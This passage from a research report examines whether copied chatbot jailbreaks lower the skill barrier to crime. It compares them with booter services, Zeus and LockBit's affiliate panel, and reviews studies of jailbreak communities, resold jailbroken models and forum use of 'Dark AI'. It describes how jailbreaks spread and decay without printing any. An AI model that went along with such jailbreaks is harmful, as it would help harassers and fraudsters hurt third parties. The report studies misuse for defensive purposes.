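All of this arithmetic describes a single moment, whereas a profitable crime has to grow and survive. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den* (2021), analysed cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship. Theirs is the six-stage account that Hughes and colleagues later applied to AI, and most of its stages correspond to some part of the model:

1. Preconditions make the crime possible at all, such as a population of victims who bank online. The model takes these for granted.
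2. Barriers to entry are the skills and resources a beginner needs. The first two examples lower them.
3. Paths to scale let an offender go from a few attempts to thousands, which raises attempts per actor.
4. Bottlenecks get in the way of that growth, like the step that stays at 0.2.
5. Defenders may be absent or ineffective at first. When they respond, the chance of success falls.
6. Saturation sets a limit, because offenders compete for the same victims and resources.

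A low-skill jailbreak mainly affects the second stage. Hughes and colleagues point out that a key obstacle to scale is often dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable money, which is harder when the police and service providers try to interfere. Fluent text does not remove much of this work, although an agent might.

Criminals also have trouble raising money. On the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the same researchers compare a cybercrime gang to "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A gang cannot attract venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits. Newcomers who expect small gains would have little to invest, so many of them would probably stay small.

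Saturation can reverse part of the initial increase in attempts. In the second example, 82% tried when the cost was 10 and the mean gain was 50. If crowding then cut the mean gain to 10, only 37% would still find it worthwhile. That is well above the original 13.5%, so a lower barrier can leave a lasting increase that is much smaller than the initial one.

The six stages apply to people who want an income. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner does not need to scale up, reinvest or find a second victim, and is not affected by competition from other offenders. Bottlenecks and saturation therefore limit crime for profit far more than crime from spite, so newcomers' motives affect both how long the increase lasts and how much harm each newcomer does.

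### The missing measurements

Nobody has measured how offender skill is distributed in the general population, or how far a given jailbreak lowers the skill threshold for a given offence. It is also unknown what share of the people who gain the ability to offend would want to. In the first example, where skilled people were already more motivated, raising that share from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 increased the rise from 16% to about 160%. We also don't know how much effort, fear and conscience each deter people from offending.

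Data on people who do offend are not much better. Murray and colleagues found little information on how many attackers there are or how often they try, and they rarely found success rates for individual steps by type of attacker. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and some keep quiet to protect their reputations. When the nine experts filled the gaps with estimates, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

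It is easier to estimate how much AI multiplies the number of attackers or their chance of success than to estimate the starting values. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Tripling a chance of 0.00032 leaves it below 0.001, while tripling a chance of 0.2 raises it to 0.6. If amateurs have never attempted a type of attack, the starting number of attackers is zero, so no ratio can be calculated. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers targeting the control systems of a uranium-processing plant.

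Controlled trials, which compare people with and without AI help, could supply some of the missing success rates. They are expensive, and partly infeasible for the most serious offences. They also cannot measure the motivated share, because the participants are doing what the researchers asked.

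## What happened when earlier cybercrime was sold as a service?

The skill needed for cybercrime has fallen several times before, because skilled people found they could earn money by selling or renting parts of an offence to less skilled customers. This market is called crime as a service, and records from some of those occasions show who took part. One service attracted large numbers of teenagers. Another let anyone join for $777, and ten people joined that way in about four months. The two services left very different amounts of work to the customer, which probably explains much of the difference in uptake.

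### From tools to services

In the 1980s, according to Hughes and colleagues, cybercrime was mostly the work of a few skilled enthusiasts who built their own tools and broke into company and government networks. As the web brought in more people during the 1990s, beginners began using tools that others had written, often with little idea of how they worked. A market in tools followed, but many were hard to use, so a second market developed for help with setting them up. Eventually it became more profitable for sellers to keep the tool, do the work themselves and charge for both.

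Zeus, a program for robbing online bank accounts, was first sold as a tool and later as a service. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, dates its appearance to 2007, when a copy cost several thousand dollars. The buyer also needed a way to get Zeus onto other people's computers and a configuration file that told it how to recognise a particular bank's website and which details to take. A beginner who could afford the program might therefore still be unable to steal anything with it.

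Then the Zeus source code leaked, and anyone could get the program for free. The leak ended the trade in Zeus itself, but a new trade replaced it, in which customers paid a monthly fee for someone else to configure and maintain the program. Of the events in this history, the leak is most like the spread of a copied jailbreak, because something expensive became free to copy and unskilled people still paid for help using it.

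Tools and services let far more people commit cybercrime than have the skill to do it unaided. In the usual account, which Collier and colleagues summarise and then add to, a very small core of people finds weaknesses in software and writes programs to exploit them. A slightly larger group packages and sells the programs, and a much larger one uses them. Other people at the edges aren't technical at all and buy services, run scams or do graphic design. Hughes and colleagues add that even the skilled members of the cybercrime underground rarely invent a new class of attack, and mostly adapt what universities, security companies and governments have already worked out.

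### Booters and their customers

A booter is a website that knocks other people's computers offline for a fee. It floods the target with more traffic than it can handle, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. The name "booter" comes from "booting" an opponent out of an online game. Many of these sites call themselves "stressers" and claim to help people test their own networks.

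Hutchings and Clayton (2016), in *Exploring the provision of online booter services*, found 63 booter websites in 2014, with a median price of $4 for a basic subscription of up to a month. According to Europol, as relayed by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, booters that police closed in 2025 still charged as little as 10 euros and required virtually no technical skill. The customer entered the target's internet address, chose the type and length of attack, and paid.

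*Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) examined leaked or published records from three booters. Of about 51,000 registered accounts, 6,918 had paid. The services had launched 637,381 attacks on some 185,000 targets, mostly home internet connections and game servers. The three booters' combined revenue was about $91,500, or 14 cents an attack.

The same records show that a small obstacle can put casual customers off. Two of the booters accepted PayPal, and 15% and 23% of their registered users bought a subscription. The third accepted only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2% of its registered users subscribed. Of its 225 support requests, 42 came from people who wanted to pay by PayPal. Karami and colleagues point out that press coverage may also have brought this booter many merely curious visitors. Still, it looks as if a fair number of people wanted to attack someone, but not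 badly enough to work out how to buy cryptocurrency. The rational choice approach predicts this of people with little to gain.

An FBI agent told a conference that the most common motive for DDoS attacks is gaining an advantage in a game, according to The Record's *Most DDoS attacks tied to gaming, business disputes, FBI and prosecutors say*. A federal prosecutor speaking alongside the agent said attacks peak during the holidays, when children are at home with new games and get angry at losing. Some businesses, particularly in Africa and Asia, also attack their competitors. The British National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) describes how young offenders typically start. After someone boots a young player out of a game, the player looks into how it happened, finds the same tools and uses them for revenge. The agency thought it a realistic possibility that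 most young British offenders were between 13 and 17 when they started, and had a handful of reports of children as young as ten. Some did not know they were committing a crime.

This fits the predictions that an easier method attracts more people, with less skill and pettier motives. But the easier method wasn't the only cause of the fall in skill. According to the National Crime Agency, the share of British children aged 5 to 15 who played games online rose from 45% in 2015 to 59% in 2019, so more young people had a reason to knock someone offline. The agency's picture of offenders also comes largely from people whom schools and police had noticed, and they may be younger and less careful than the rest.

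Many customers of cybercrime services did very little with them. *More Amazon Than Mafia* (Musotto and Wall, 2022) examines the records of a booter it calls StressSquadZ. Of its 1,451 members, 285 paid for anything and only 127, or 9%, appear to have carried out an attack. About half of all payments were for a $1.99 trial, but these brought in less than a tenth of the revenue, while 14 payments for the most expensive plans brought in about a third. Based on what customers paid, Musotto and Wall class the trial buyers as amateurs and the biggest spenders as professionals. Price is at best a rough guide to skill, though, because some trial buyers later upgraded.

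In 2026, police forces working with Europol had data on more than three million user accounts from seized booter databases, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). But one person can open several accounts, and if StressSquadZ's 9% was typical of other booters, most accounts never launched an attack.

The National Crime Agency looked at 67 young people who had been involved in DDoS incidents and found that eight (12%) had gone on to more serious cybercrime. Those who progressed tended to be interested in computing and to value the recognition they got from others online. Beginners, by contrast, often learnt to use the tools from videos before they had talked to anyone on a forum. This supports the suggestion that opportunity largely determines who tries an offence, and that contacts matter more in whether they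 continue.

Booters also increased the number of attacks far more than the harm done by each one. Collier and colleagues describe denial of service as once a rare and damaging offence, which small groups committed for political or personal reasons. It then became a mass-market product. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that booters account for hundreds of thousands of attacks a year, typically lasting five to ten minutes, and that few are powerful enough to bring down a major site. The attacks can still overwhelm a home connection or an unprotected server, and teenagers have used them to disrupt online exams.

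### Who did the work?

The people running booters were fairly similar to their customers. Hutchings and Clayton reached 51 of the sites and got 13 replies. Of the ten respondents who gave personal details, nine were aged 16 to 24 and eight were students. Some had used booters before running one. Hutchings and Clayton estimated that a typical site took in between $3,700 and $5,400 a month, a good income for a student, but they based this on customer numbers reported by only six sites.

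Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran booters and read discussions on underground forums. They found that booter operators spent most of their time on maintenance. The largest booters used dozens of servers, and someone had to rent, configure and maintain them, and find new ones when a hosting company closed the account. Someone also had to collect the money and help customers who couldn't make the site work. Forum moderators read huge numbers of posts and complaints, either unpaid or for around $20 a month.

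This work took more persistence than expertise. Administrators relied on rules of thumb they had picked up from each other, and often couldn't explain why a trick worked. Many did the dull parts by hand because they didn't know how to automate them. The work also brought no prestige, since other hackers admire technical brilliance and notice a server administrator only when something breaks. One former provider lost all motivation after almost a year and left. Such departures hurt booters because competent administrators were scarce and unreliable ones soon lost customers.

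Selling cybercrime as a service created work for people of modest skill as well as experts, and much of what customers paid for was having someone else do the tedious upkeep. A jailbroken chatbot can explain how to run a server, but the person who asked still has to fix it when it fails.

### What was really for sale

Booters might be an exception, because their customers wanted to annoy someone and did not have to make money from it. For crime that pays, the best evidence is from van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018). *Plug and Prey?* examines which parts of a profitable cybercrime a person could buy. It splits eight criminal business models, including ransomware, card fraud and fake technical support, into the components each one needs. The team then trained software to sort about 44,000 listings by component, using data from eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and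 2017. They used customer feedback as a minimum count of sales.

The table gives some of their results. Cash-out covers ways of turning a crime into money, and a botnet is a network of infected computers under someone else's control. Guides are written instructions, which van Wegberg and colleagues counted separately, as goods for consumers.

| On sale | Listings | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
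| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7,864,000 |
| Websites, proxies and hacked computers | 664 | $286,000 |
| E-mail lists and spam services | 550 | $97,000 |
| Malicious software | 310 | $58,000 |
| Botnets | 125 | $47,000 |
| Guides | 5,049 | $2,621,000 |

Cash-out made up 93% of the revenue from components, but much of what was sold under this heading was raw material or advice. Buyers still had to get the money themselves, which is the hardest step for a newcomer. The best-selling items were card numbers. Some came from real stolen cards, while others were computer-generated numbers that pass a simple check although no bank has issued them. The buyer of a card number still has to spend it before the bank notices. Other popular items were guides to making money and to recruiting "money mules", people who move stolen funds through their own accounts.

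Several components were missing altogether. Van Wegberg and colleagues searched all the listings by keyword and still found no one selling customer support for victims, or the code that alters a bank's web page in a victim's browser. They also point out that sellers offered phone lines and numbers, but not the callers fraudsters need to talk victims into a scam.

The FBI put ransomware proceeds at more than $1 billion in 2016. Malicious software, ways to distribute it and ways to cash out all seemed to be for sale, so newcomers should have been buying and combining them, pushing up sales. Sales of these components grew, but not rapidly, and van Wegberg and colleagues infer that some critical part of the business was still hard to buy. They accept that the trade may instead have happened elsewhere. Anonymous markets suit standard goods and one-off purchases, but they are a poor place to sell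 subscriptions or recruit partners, as ransomware groups came to do.

The guides may be the most relevant product for AI. Long before chatbots, anyone could buy written instructions for scams, and the markets recorded at least 57,000 sales of guides. Van Wegberg and colleagues distinguish selling someone a guide from doing part of the crime for them. A jailbroken chatbot is better than a guide because it can answer questions and adapt to the buyer's situation. But if people had mainly lacked instructions, the guides should already have helped more newcomers succeed than the modest trade in components suggests.

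### Phishing kits

A phishing kit contains an imitation of a real login page and a program that collects whatever victims type into it. The buyer doesn't have to build a website, but still has to keep the page online, get enough messages past spam filters, and make money from the stolen details.

Van Wegberg and colleagues did not count kits separately, but they found that the materials used with a kit were cheap, with a median price of $7.34 for listings in the e-mail category. The best-selling items were lists of addresses, and databases with enough personal information for a fraudster to write to each victim individually. Market records like these don't show how skilled the buyers were, but they suggest that the e-mail trade was small. It received about 4,700 pieces of feedback in six years, compared with 237,000 for cash-out.

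One explanation is that phishing kits compete with the stolen data they are used to collect. Someone who wants stolen card details can run a phishing campaign or buy details from someone who has already stolen them. The median cash-out listing cost $14.85, and for an unskilled person buying is plainly less trouble. If that is right, cheap phishing materials would have been most useful to people who could collect details in bulk and sell them on, and a chatbot that writes the messages would help the same people. This explanation would also fit the lack of a surge in reported phishing after ChatGPT's release.

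### Ransomware affiliates

Ransomware groups now work with affiliates. The group provides the software and a control panel, and the affiliate breaks into the victim's network, locks the files and takes most of the ransom. An analysis reported in Hackread's *LockBit Leak Shows Affiliates Use Pressure Tactics, Rarely Get Paid* compares LockBit, which first appeared in 2019, to a franchise.

In late 2024 LockBit made it easier to join by opening a "Lite" version of its panel to anyone who paid a $777 registration fee, according to the security company Trellix. Searchlight Cyber reports an interview in which LockBit's leader claimed that a newcomer could start work within five minutes of paying, and that people who proved they were experienced at breaking into networks would get a better panel. Someone later hacked the Lite panel and published its database, which covered 19 December 2024 to 29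 April 2025.

The security company Gen Digital counted 40 active affiliates in the leaked data. Only ten had joined by paying the fee, and it is unclear how the others got in. Nineteen victims paid ransoms worth about $2.66 million in June 2025, or roughly $140,000 each, and the affiliates kept 80%. If each ransom went to a single affiliate, at least 21 of the 40 earned nothing through the panel in those months. ITPro's *LockBit data dump reveals a treasure trove of intel* reports that Trellix counted 18 payments and concluded that affiliates' success varied widely, which indicated differences in skill. LockBit earned roughly $456,000 in commission on ransoms and $7,770 from the ten registration fees, so it made far more from affiliates who succeeded than from selling entry to beginners.

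Renting the software therefore did not remove the need for skill. An affiliate still has to get into a company's network, find what matters there and bargain with the victim. The low number of paying recruits may have other causes too. Police disrupted LockBit in 2024, which probably hurt its reputation, and TRM Labs' *LockBit Leak Provides Insight into Ransomware-as-a-Service (RaaS) Enterprise* describes a sharp drop in the group's activity during 2025 even though it kept recruiting. The data cover one panel over a short period, and nobody knows whether the ten who paid were novices. Even so, many people could have afforded the price, yet the panel attracted far fewer paying customers than booters did.

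### How far does the comparison apply to jailbreaks?

A booter's customer has almost nothing to do beyond picking a target, and can see that the attack worked when the opponent drops out of the game. Someone who copies a jailbreak still has to judge the output and find a way to do harm with it. If they use the jailbreak to get malicious code, they are in roughly the same position as the buyers of Zeus, who still had to set up the program, deliver it and make money from it. They may be worse off, because Zeus worked, and a novice can't tell whether a chatbot's code does.

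Jailbreaks should therefore attract a crowd like the one booters attracted, but mainly where the model's output is harmful by itself, such as an abusive message or a humiliating picture, or where an agent carries out the remaining steps. Where the person still has to break into something or move stolen money, ransomware affiliates are a better comparison, and their experience suggests fewer newcomers and many failures.

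In other respects a jailbreak is easier to take up than any of these services, because it usually costs nothing. If having to pay in Bitcoin put off would-be booter customers, removing payment should bring in people who would never have spent $4 on an attack. Many of them would presumably be as inactive as most of StressSquadZ's members.

A copied jailbreak also leaves less evidence. Booter customers had to open an account with a criminal service and pay it, so police who seized the service's database got a list of customers. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a web page doesn't have to register with a seller. The AI provider can still see the conversation and holds some account details, but if the person runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no record outside their home.

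A jailbreak also has no operator. Police can arrest the person who runs a booter, PayPal can close their account, or they may get bored and quit. None of this works on text that thousands of people have copied. But nobody maintains that text for its users either. When a developer trains a model to resist a particular jailbreak, people who merely copied it must find another. Anyone who can keep supplying working jailbreaks has something to sell, much as people who could configure Zeus did after the program became free.

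Operators sometimes also restrain their customers. Collier and colleagues found a booter that forbade attacks on schools and educational websites, and a drug market whose administrator threw out fentanyl sellers. Operators often did this to avoid police attention, but some had sincere views about what was acceptable and enforced them with bans. A person using a copied jailbreak has no such operator to restrain them. If the AI provider's remaining safeguards also fail, or the model is running on the person's own machine, only their conscience and fear of getting caught can stop them.

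## Who takes part in jailbreak communities, and what do they want?

In the first years after ChatGPT's release, many of the people who wrote jailbreaks were hobbyists who posted them openly on Reddit, a site of user-run forums called subreddits; on Discord, a chat service divided into servers that people join by invitation; and on websites for sharing prompts. These are not crime forums, although Bitsight has found that cybercriminals share jailbreaks too. The members' motives matter because this report's predictions are partly about motives, and because anyone can use the jailbreaks that hobbyists publish.

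### Where people share jailbreaks

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from three subreddits, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. People had posted the prompts between December 2022 and December 2023. Relying largely on users' own labels, the researchers classified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, which came from 803 accounts.

Shen and colleagues also report 131 jailbreak "communities", but these are groups of similarly worded prompts, not people. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts spread each of these small groups over 42 days. For the larger groups, the averages were 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on and modify the jailbreaks that work, while the others soon disappear.

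Many accounts shared jailbreaks, and no small core posted nearly all of them. Of the 803 accounts, 632 shared only one jailbreak. Another 28 stayed active for more than 100 days and averaged nine jailbreaks each, or about 250 in all, 18% of the total. The busiest account posted 36 over 250 days. Posting was more concentrated in some places. Three accounts posted all 61 jailbreaks found on one Discord server, while 254 accounts posted the 405 on FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website. People also post jailbreaks they did not write, so there may have been fewer authors than accounts.

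People shared most of the jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord until August 2023, but from September they shared more than 75% on websites. A jailbreak typically appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached a website 23 days later on average. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because members had asked each other not to post them publicly, to avoid attention. *PromptTrend* (2025), a later study, found that 42.9% of jailbreaks first appeared on Discord. The two studies monitored different sources, so this may not mean that people had moved back.

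The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit cited its rule against interfering with the normal use of the site. At about the same time, the social network X announced terms that would forbid jailbreaking from January 2026. Some of the subreddit's members moved to Discord servers and others to decentralised platforms, but PiunikaWeb's article was written within hours of the ban, too early to know how many.

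### Inventing, adapting and copying

A few members of jailbreak communities invent new ways to get past a model's safeguards. A larger number adapt and publish jailbreaks, and many more just copy them.

The best study of the people who invent jailbreaks is *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025), which is based on interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers approached the people who were most active in public discussions of jailbreaking and asked each of them to suggest others. One interviewee's impression was that the whole active group was perhaps a dozen people on Twitter, though ChatGPT was then at most about two months old.

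The interviewees needed skill to invent jailbreaks, but not necessarily technical training. They included researchers, programmers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and two had no education beyond high school. Most of those who did not jailbreak models for a living spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. They relied on intuition built through practice, because developers kept changing the models and a prompt that worked one day might fail the next.

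Alex Albert told Fortune (2023) that he used his website, Jailbreak Chat, to publish jailbreaks he had collected from Reddit and other forums, along with some of his own. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that visitors to the site could submit jailbreaks, which went online after a brief check, and that registered users voted on whether they worked. The most popular appeared at the top, so a newcomer could pick one that others had tested and use it without knowing why it worked.

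The difference between adapting and copying matters most when a developer improves its safeguards. Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks from the 11 largest groups on successive versions of GPT-3.5. On average, the jailbreaks succeeded 69% of the time on the March 2023 version but only 10% on the November version. Rewording them recovered part of the loss, bringing the success rate to 39% at best. People who could only copy a jailbreak had to wait for someone else to adapt it. In *PromptTrend*'s later tests, jailbreaks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time and those from Reddit 2.1%, so copying one probably disappointed many people.

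People who copy jailbreaks leave little public trace. Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks from 183 accounts on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, about 1.4% of its membership. That understates how many members published jailbreaks, because the researchers could extract only prompts posted in a standard format. The remaining members presumably included many who copied jailbreaks, but also journalists, researchers and people who joined and never came back. The 229,000 members therefore should not all be counted as people who jailbroke a model, let alone as people who misused one to harm someone.

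The motives of people who invent jailbreaks are also a poor guide to the motives of people who copy them. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees noticed that users could manipulate a website that generated illustrated children's stories. The interviewee did not attack the site but explained the weakness to others, who then made it show pictures of beheadings. Although they attacked someone else's AI system rather than a chatbot they were using themselves, a published jailbreak can pass from a harmless person to a harmful one in the same way.

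### Curiosity, status and safety testing

The best evidence on how common each motive is comes from a survey of ordinary users. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. About 28% of these users had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, and half of those who tried had done so more than once. Weekly users made up 36% of the adults screened, so the 28% who had tried represent roughly one UK adult in ten.

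This definition of jailbreaking is very broad, because it would include rewording a refused question and trying again. The 231 people who had tried it could give more than one reason. Between 120 and 129 of them gave each of these reasons: entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits and seeking specific information. Women made up 26% of the group, compared with 42% of all respondents. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" describes most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking" does.

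However, the survey cannot show that malicious motives are rare. Its three standard answers did not include harassment or making money, and only two people added their own reason. People might also have been reluctant to admit malicious motives, even anonymously.

Curiosity and play were just as prominent among the enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed. The researchers recorded almost 27 hours of video calls and analysed them using grounded theory, which builds an explanation from themes in the data. Most interviewees (defined as more than 14 people, without an exact count) said they did it for fun. One described getting absorbed for an hour or two in a question they hadn't meant to pursue. Albert likewise compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game.

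Some of the games involved getting a model to describe something illegal, such as making drugs or evading tax, and one interviewee challenged friends and family to try. A provider that saw only the request could not easily tell such a player from someone who wanted to make the drugs. *F*ck Around and Find Out* (ONeill, 2025), a work in progress, examines whether some of this adversarial play is a way of learning how AI models work. Whether or not the play is educational, an answer that only the player sees does not directly harm anyone else.

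Many interviewees also mentioned status. They liked getting credit for adding something new to the discussion, and one had reached about 100,000 people with a comic piece written by ChatGPT. They were also careful to credit each other. Seeking status this way doesn't in itself harm third parties, but it rewards people for publishing jailbreaks, which lets others copy them. Only one interviewee recalled any criticism for publicising jailbreaks.

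Others wanted to make AI safer. Some of the 28 interviewees worked on professional red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Many, including hobbyists, worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly. One wanted to show the public that developers did not have their models under control. The volunteers also helped the professionals, who borrowed techniques from Twitter when they began testing language models. This work can protect third parties if developers fix the weaknesses, but publishing a weakness before it is fixed also helps people who want to exploit it.

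All the interviewees denied any interest in doing harm. That is weak evidence about jailbreakers in general, because Inie and colleagues looked for people who shared their work openly and made the absence of malice part of their definition of red teaming. The researchers also acknowledge that participants would be unlikely to confess to a crime. Even a random sample of 28 could easily miss a rare motive. If one jailbreaker in 100 had criminal aims, a sample of that size would include none of them about 75% of the time.

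The survey and the interviews support part of the prediction that easier methods attract people with weaker motives. Many people tried to get past refusals out of curiosity. But the prediction was about harmful misuse, and many of these people seem to have done nothing more than jailbreak the model.

### Fiction, censorship, harassment and profit

There is much less evidence on the other motives. Some people want fiction that a chatbot refuses to write. One of Grosse and Ebert's respondents was working on a book with a gory scene. Neither their survey nor the interviews measured how many jailbreakers want violent or sexual stories.

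The closest figure on interest in sexual role-play comes from *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of subreddits about AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Sexual role-play was the main topic of less than 8% of posts about relationships with these chatbots, while companionship and romance were each the main topic of about six times as many. The figure for sexual role-play is probably too low, because some subreddits forbid explicit material and people may prefer to discuss it in private. The study also gave each post only one topic, so a post mainly about companionship was counted under companionship even if it mentioned sex. People who use AI companions are also not necessarily jailbreakers. Sexual fiction about invented adults has no obvious third-party victim if it is kept private.

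Objection to censorship is difficult to separate from other motives, since someone who resents a refusal may also want the answer. One person told Grosse and Ebert that the chatbot had misunderstood a request and that they were doing nothing wrong. In *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech's new pastime* (The Star, Malaysia, 2023), Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, suggests that jailbreaks can give people a sense of control over new technology. These remarks show that some people jailbreak chatbots because they object to censorship, but not how many do. Whether a jailbreak hurts anyone else depends on what the person wanted the model to produce.

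The Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025) describes a case of harassment that WIRED found in a subreddit that Reddit has since banned. A user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked for a version with her in a bikini, which another user made. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED reported them. The requester may have wanted sexual entertainment more than revenge, but the woman was a victim either way. The requester needed no skill, because another member made the image. One case does not show how often this happens, and harassers have good reason not to describe their motives to researchers.

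Profit is an easier motive to observe, because sellers have to advertise. In late 2023, Shen and colleagues noticed people packaging jailbreaks with AI models and offering them on websites as ready-made services. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes a more recent example, Kriminal, a subscription chatbot with five price levels that advertises openly to cybercriminals. Researchers at ThreatDown, a security company, found that it was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's Grok model.

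Kriminal fits the prediction that some skilled people become suppliers. But most people in the open communities seem to give jailbreaks away, so a seller has to offer something more. Customers are probably paying for upkeep, as they did with earlier cybercrime services. Paid safety testers also make money from jailbreaks, but their work may prevent harm, whereas a seller who markets to criminals can expect other people to be harmed. Neither the survey nor the interviews show what share of jailbreakers sell to criminals.

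### Does the hobby lead to crime?

Inie and colleagues interviewed each person once, and Grosse and Ebert ran one survey. Shen and colleagues followed accounts for months but saw only the prompts those accounts posted. None of these studies can show whether people who start jailbreaking for fun later turn to crime, so the evidence has to come from other hobbies.

The nearest comparison is the National Crime Agency's finding that 12% of a group of young people involved in denial-of-service incidents went on to more serious cybercrime. Many people who invent jailbreaks share the interest in computing and liking for recognition that were typical of those who progressed. But the young people in that study had already been involved in attacks and had come to the authorities' attention. Most hobbyist jailbreakers have probably done nothing comparable, so 12% is likely too high for them. Even a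 tiny rate could matter in a large community, though, since one in 1,000 of r/ChatGPTJailbreak's members would be 229 people.

Older technical hobbies suggest that breaking rules and committing crime can overlap without one leading to the other. Inie and colleagues note that early iPhone owners jailbroke their phones to change the background picture and to install pirated software. They also cite Robert Tappan Morris, who brought down the early internet in 1988 by releasing a self-spreading program to see whether it could be done. Morris caused serious damage without being a career criminal. A curious person who jailbreaks a chatbot usually gets only text, but one who jailbreaks an agent connected to real computer systems could do harm before deciding whether to go any further.

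There are also reasons to expect few jailbreakers to move on to crime. Someone who learns to get past a refusal has learned only a small part of most crime scripts. A talented jailbreaker can also look for legal work, and one of Inie and colleagues' interviewees said they were doing it to get hired. If social learning theory is right, whether people turn to crime depends more on the company they keep than on the technique they learn, and a beginner in the open communities could meet people who worried about harm as well as people who wanted to cause it.

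Reddit's ban may have changed who jailbreakers associate with. If casual members lost interest while committed ones moved to invitation-only servers, fewer beginners would come across jailbreaking by chance, but those who followed them there might meet more people who approve of misuse. The ban could then reduce the number of people who try jailbreaking while making those who continue more likely to commit crimes.

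## Have underground forums gained capable newcomers?

Beginners in cybercrime have long gone to underground forums for tools, advice and company. If low-skill jailbreaks were turning beginners into competent offenders, some of them should appear there with programs they could not have written before. Two research teams have read forum discussions of AI to learn how criminals use it. Both found plenty of curiosity but no group of novices whom AI had made capable. But neither team counted new accounts or followed individual beginners over time, so the number of newcomers could have risen unnoticed.

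### What beginners got out of AI

For the larger study, Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for words connected with AI. They kept threads that began between 1 November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025. This left 97,895 threads, and they read 3,203 of them closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the subjects into which software had sorted the threads. They used a language model to pick the other 2,603, which seemed to be about vibe coding. Vibe coding means having an AI model write a program from a plain-language description without worrying much about the code.

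The findings depended heavily on how the threads were chosen. The threads the language model picked were longer and more detailed, and reading only those would have given the impression that members spent much of their time building software with AI. The other samples showed that vibe coding was a fairly small part of what members did with AI. More often, they tried to use it to make money from fake accounts, mass-produced web pages and low-level fraud.

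Many forum members wanted to try what Hughes and colleagues call "Dark AI", chatbots whose sellers advertise them as jailbroken or retrained for crime. Most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. Some members excitedly posted excerpts of a chatbot discussing illegal subjects, usually in very general terms. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices learned successfully from these tools or got working programs out of them. Members complained that the code failed unless the user already knew enough to correct it. One warned that people without basic programming knowledge would not know which part had broken and would struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it.

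Beginners could also use ready-made scripts instead of AI. Forum members sell scripts that others have already used, or give them away once they become less effective. A beginner could therefore already do a fair amount of routine cybercrime without writing any code, which limited the uplift from AI. But ready-made scripts aren't always better than what AI writes. One member tried ten of them for a simple email task before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time.

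People who could already program gained more. They asked ordinary chatbots about error messages instead of searching the web, mostly for their day jobs or hobby projects, and didn't need a jailbreak. Even they reported little that was specific to crime. When someone posted a chatbot-assisted method for disguising malicious software, a more experienced member joked that security analysts facing such work could go home after an hour. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of a member using AI to find a new security flaw.

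The threads also support Hughes and colleagues' view that beginners join forums for company as well as knowledge. Members objected when forum owners added chatbots to their sites, and one explained that they came for human interaction and could talk to an AI elsewhere. Even the threads about Dark AI were partly a social activity, much like buying a trivial hacking tool to feel part of the group. This fits social learning theory, but the evidence is biased toward people who like forums, because someone content to learn alone from a chatbot would not be posting there.

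### Jailbreaks that last a week

In the early threads, members reported some success at jailbreaking mainstream chatbots. From late 2024 they were mostly frustrated, saying that jailbreaks had become hard to find and that those that worked usually lasted a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues did not test any jailbreaks, but the complaints fit the fall in success rates that Shen and colleagues measured on successive versions of GPT-3.5.

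A beginner who can only copy jailbreaks may find one after it has stopped working, and a month-long fraud could need several in a row. Some forum members turned to open-weight models, where an old jailbreak keeps working because the developer cannot update a copy on someone else's computer. These models were slower and less capable, and needed substantial hardware.

Jailbreaks also became more elaborate. In the second quarter of 2026, a member posted one that involved connecting several technical tools, so using it took technical skill. If that is typical, publishing a jailbreak now helps a smaller and more skilled group than it did in 2023. This doesn't show whether safeguards reduce misuse overall, since people who give up on one model may use another.

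### Vibercrime and the stand-alone complex

Hughes and colleagues compare what they read with two imagined futures. In the milder one, "vibercrime", criminals adopt AI piecemeal and the business of cybercrime stays much as it is. Skilled programmers get more done, although checking the AI's code uses some of the time they save. Easier entry attracts more unskilled people, who produce a glut of shoddy services running on code they do not understand.

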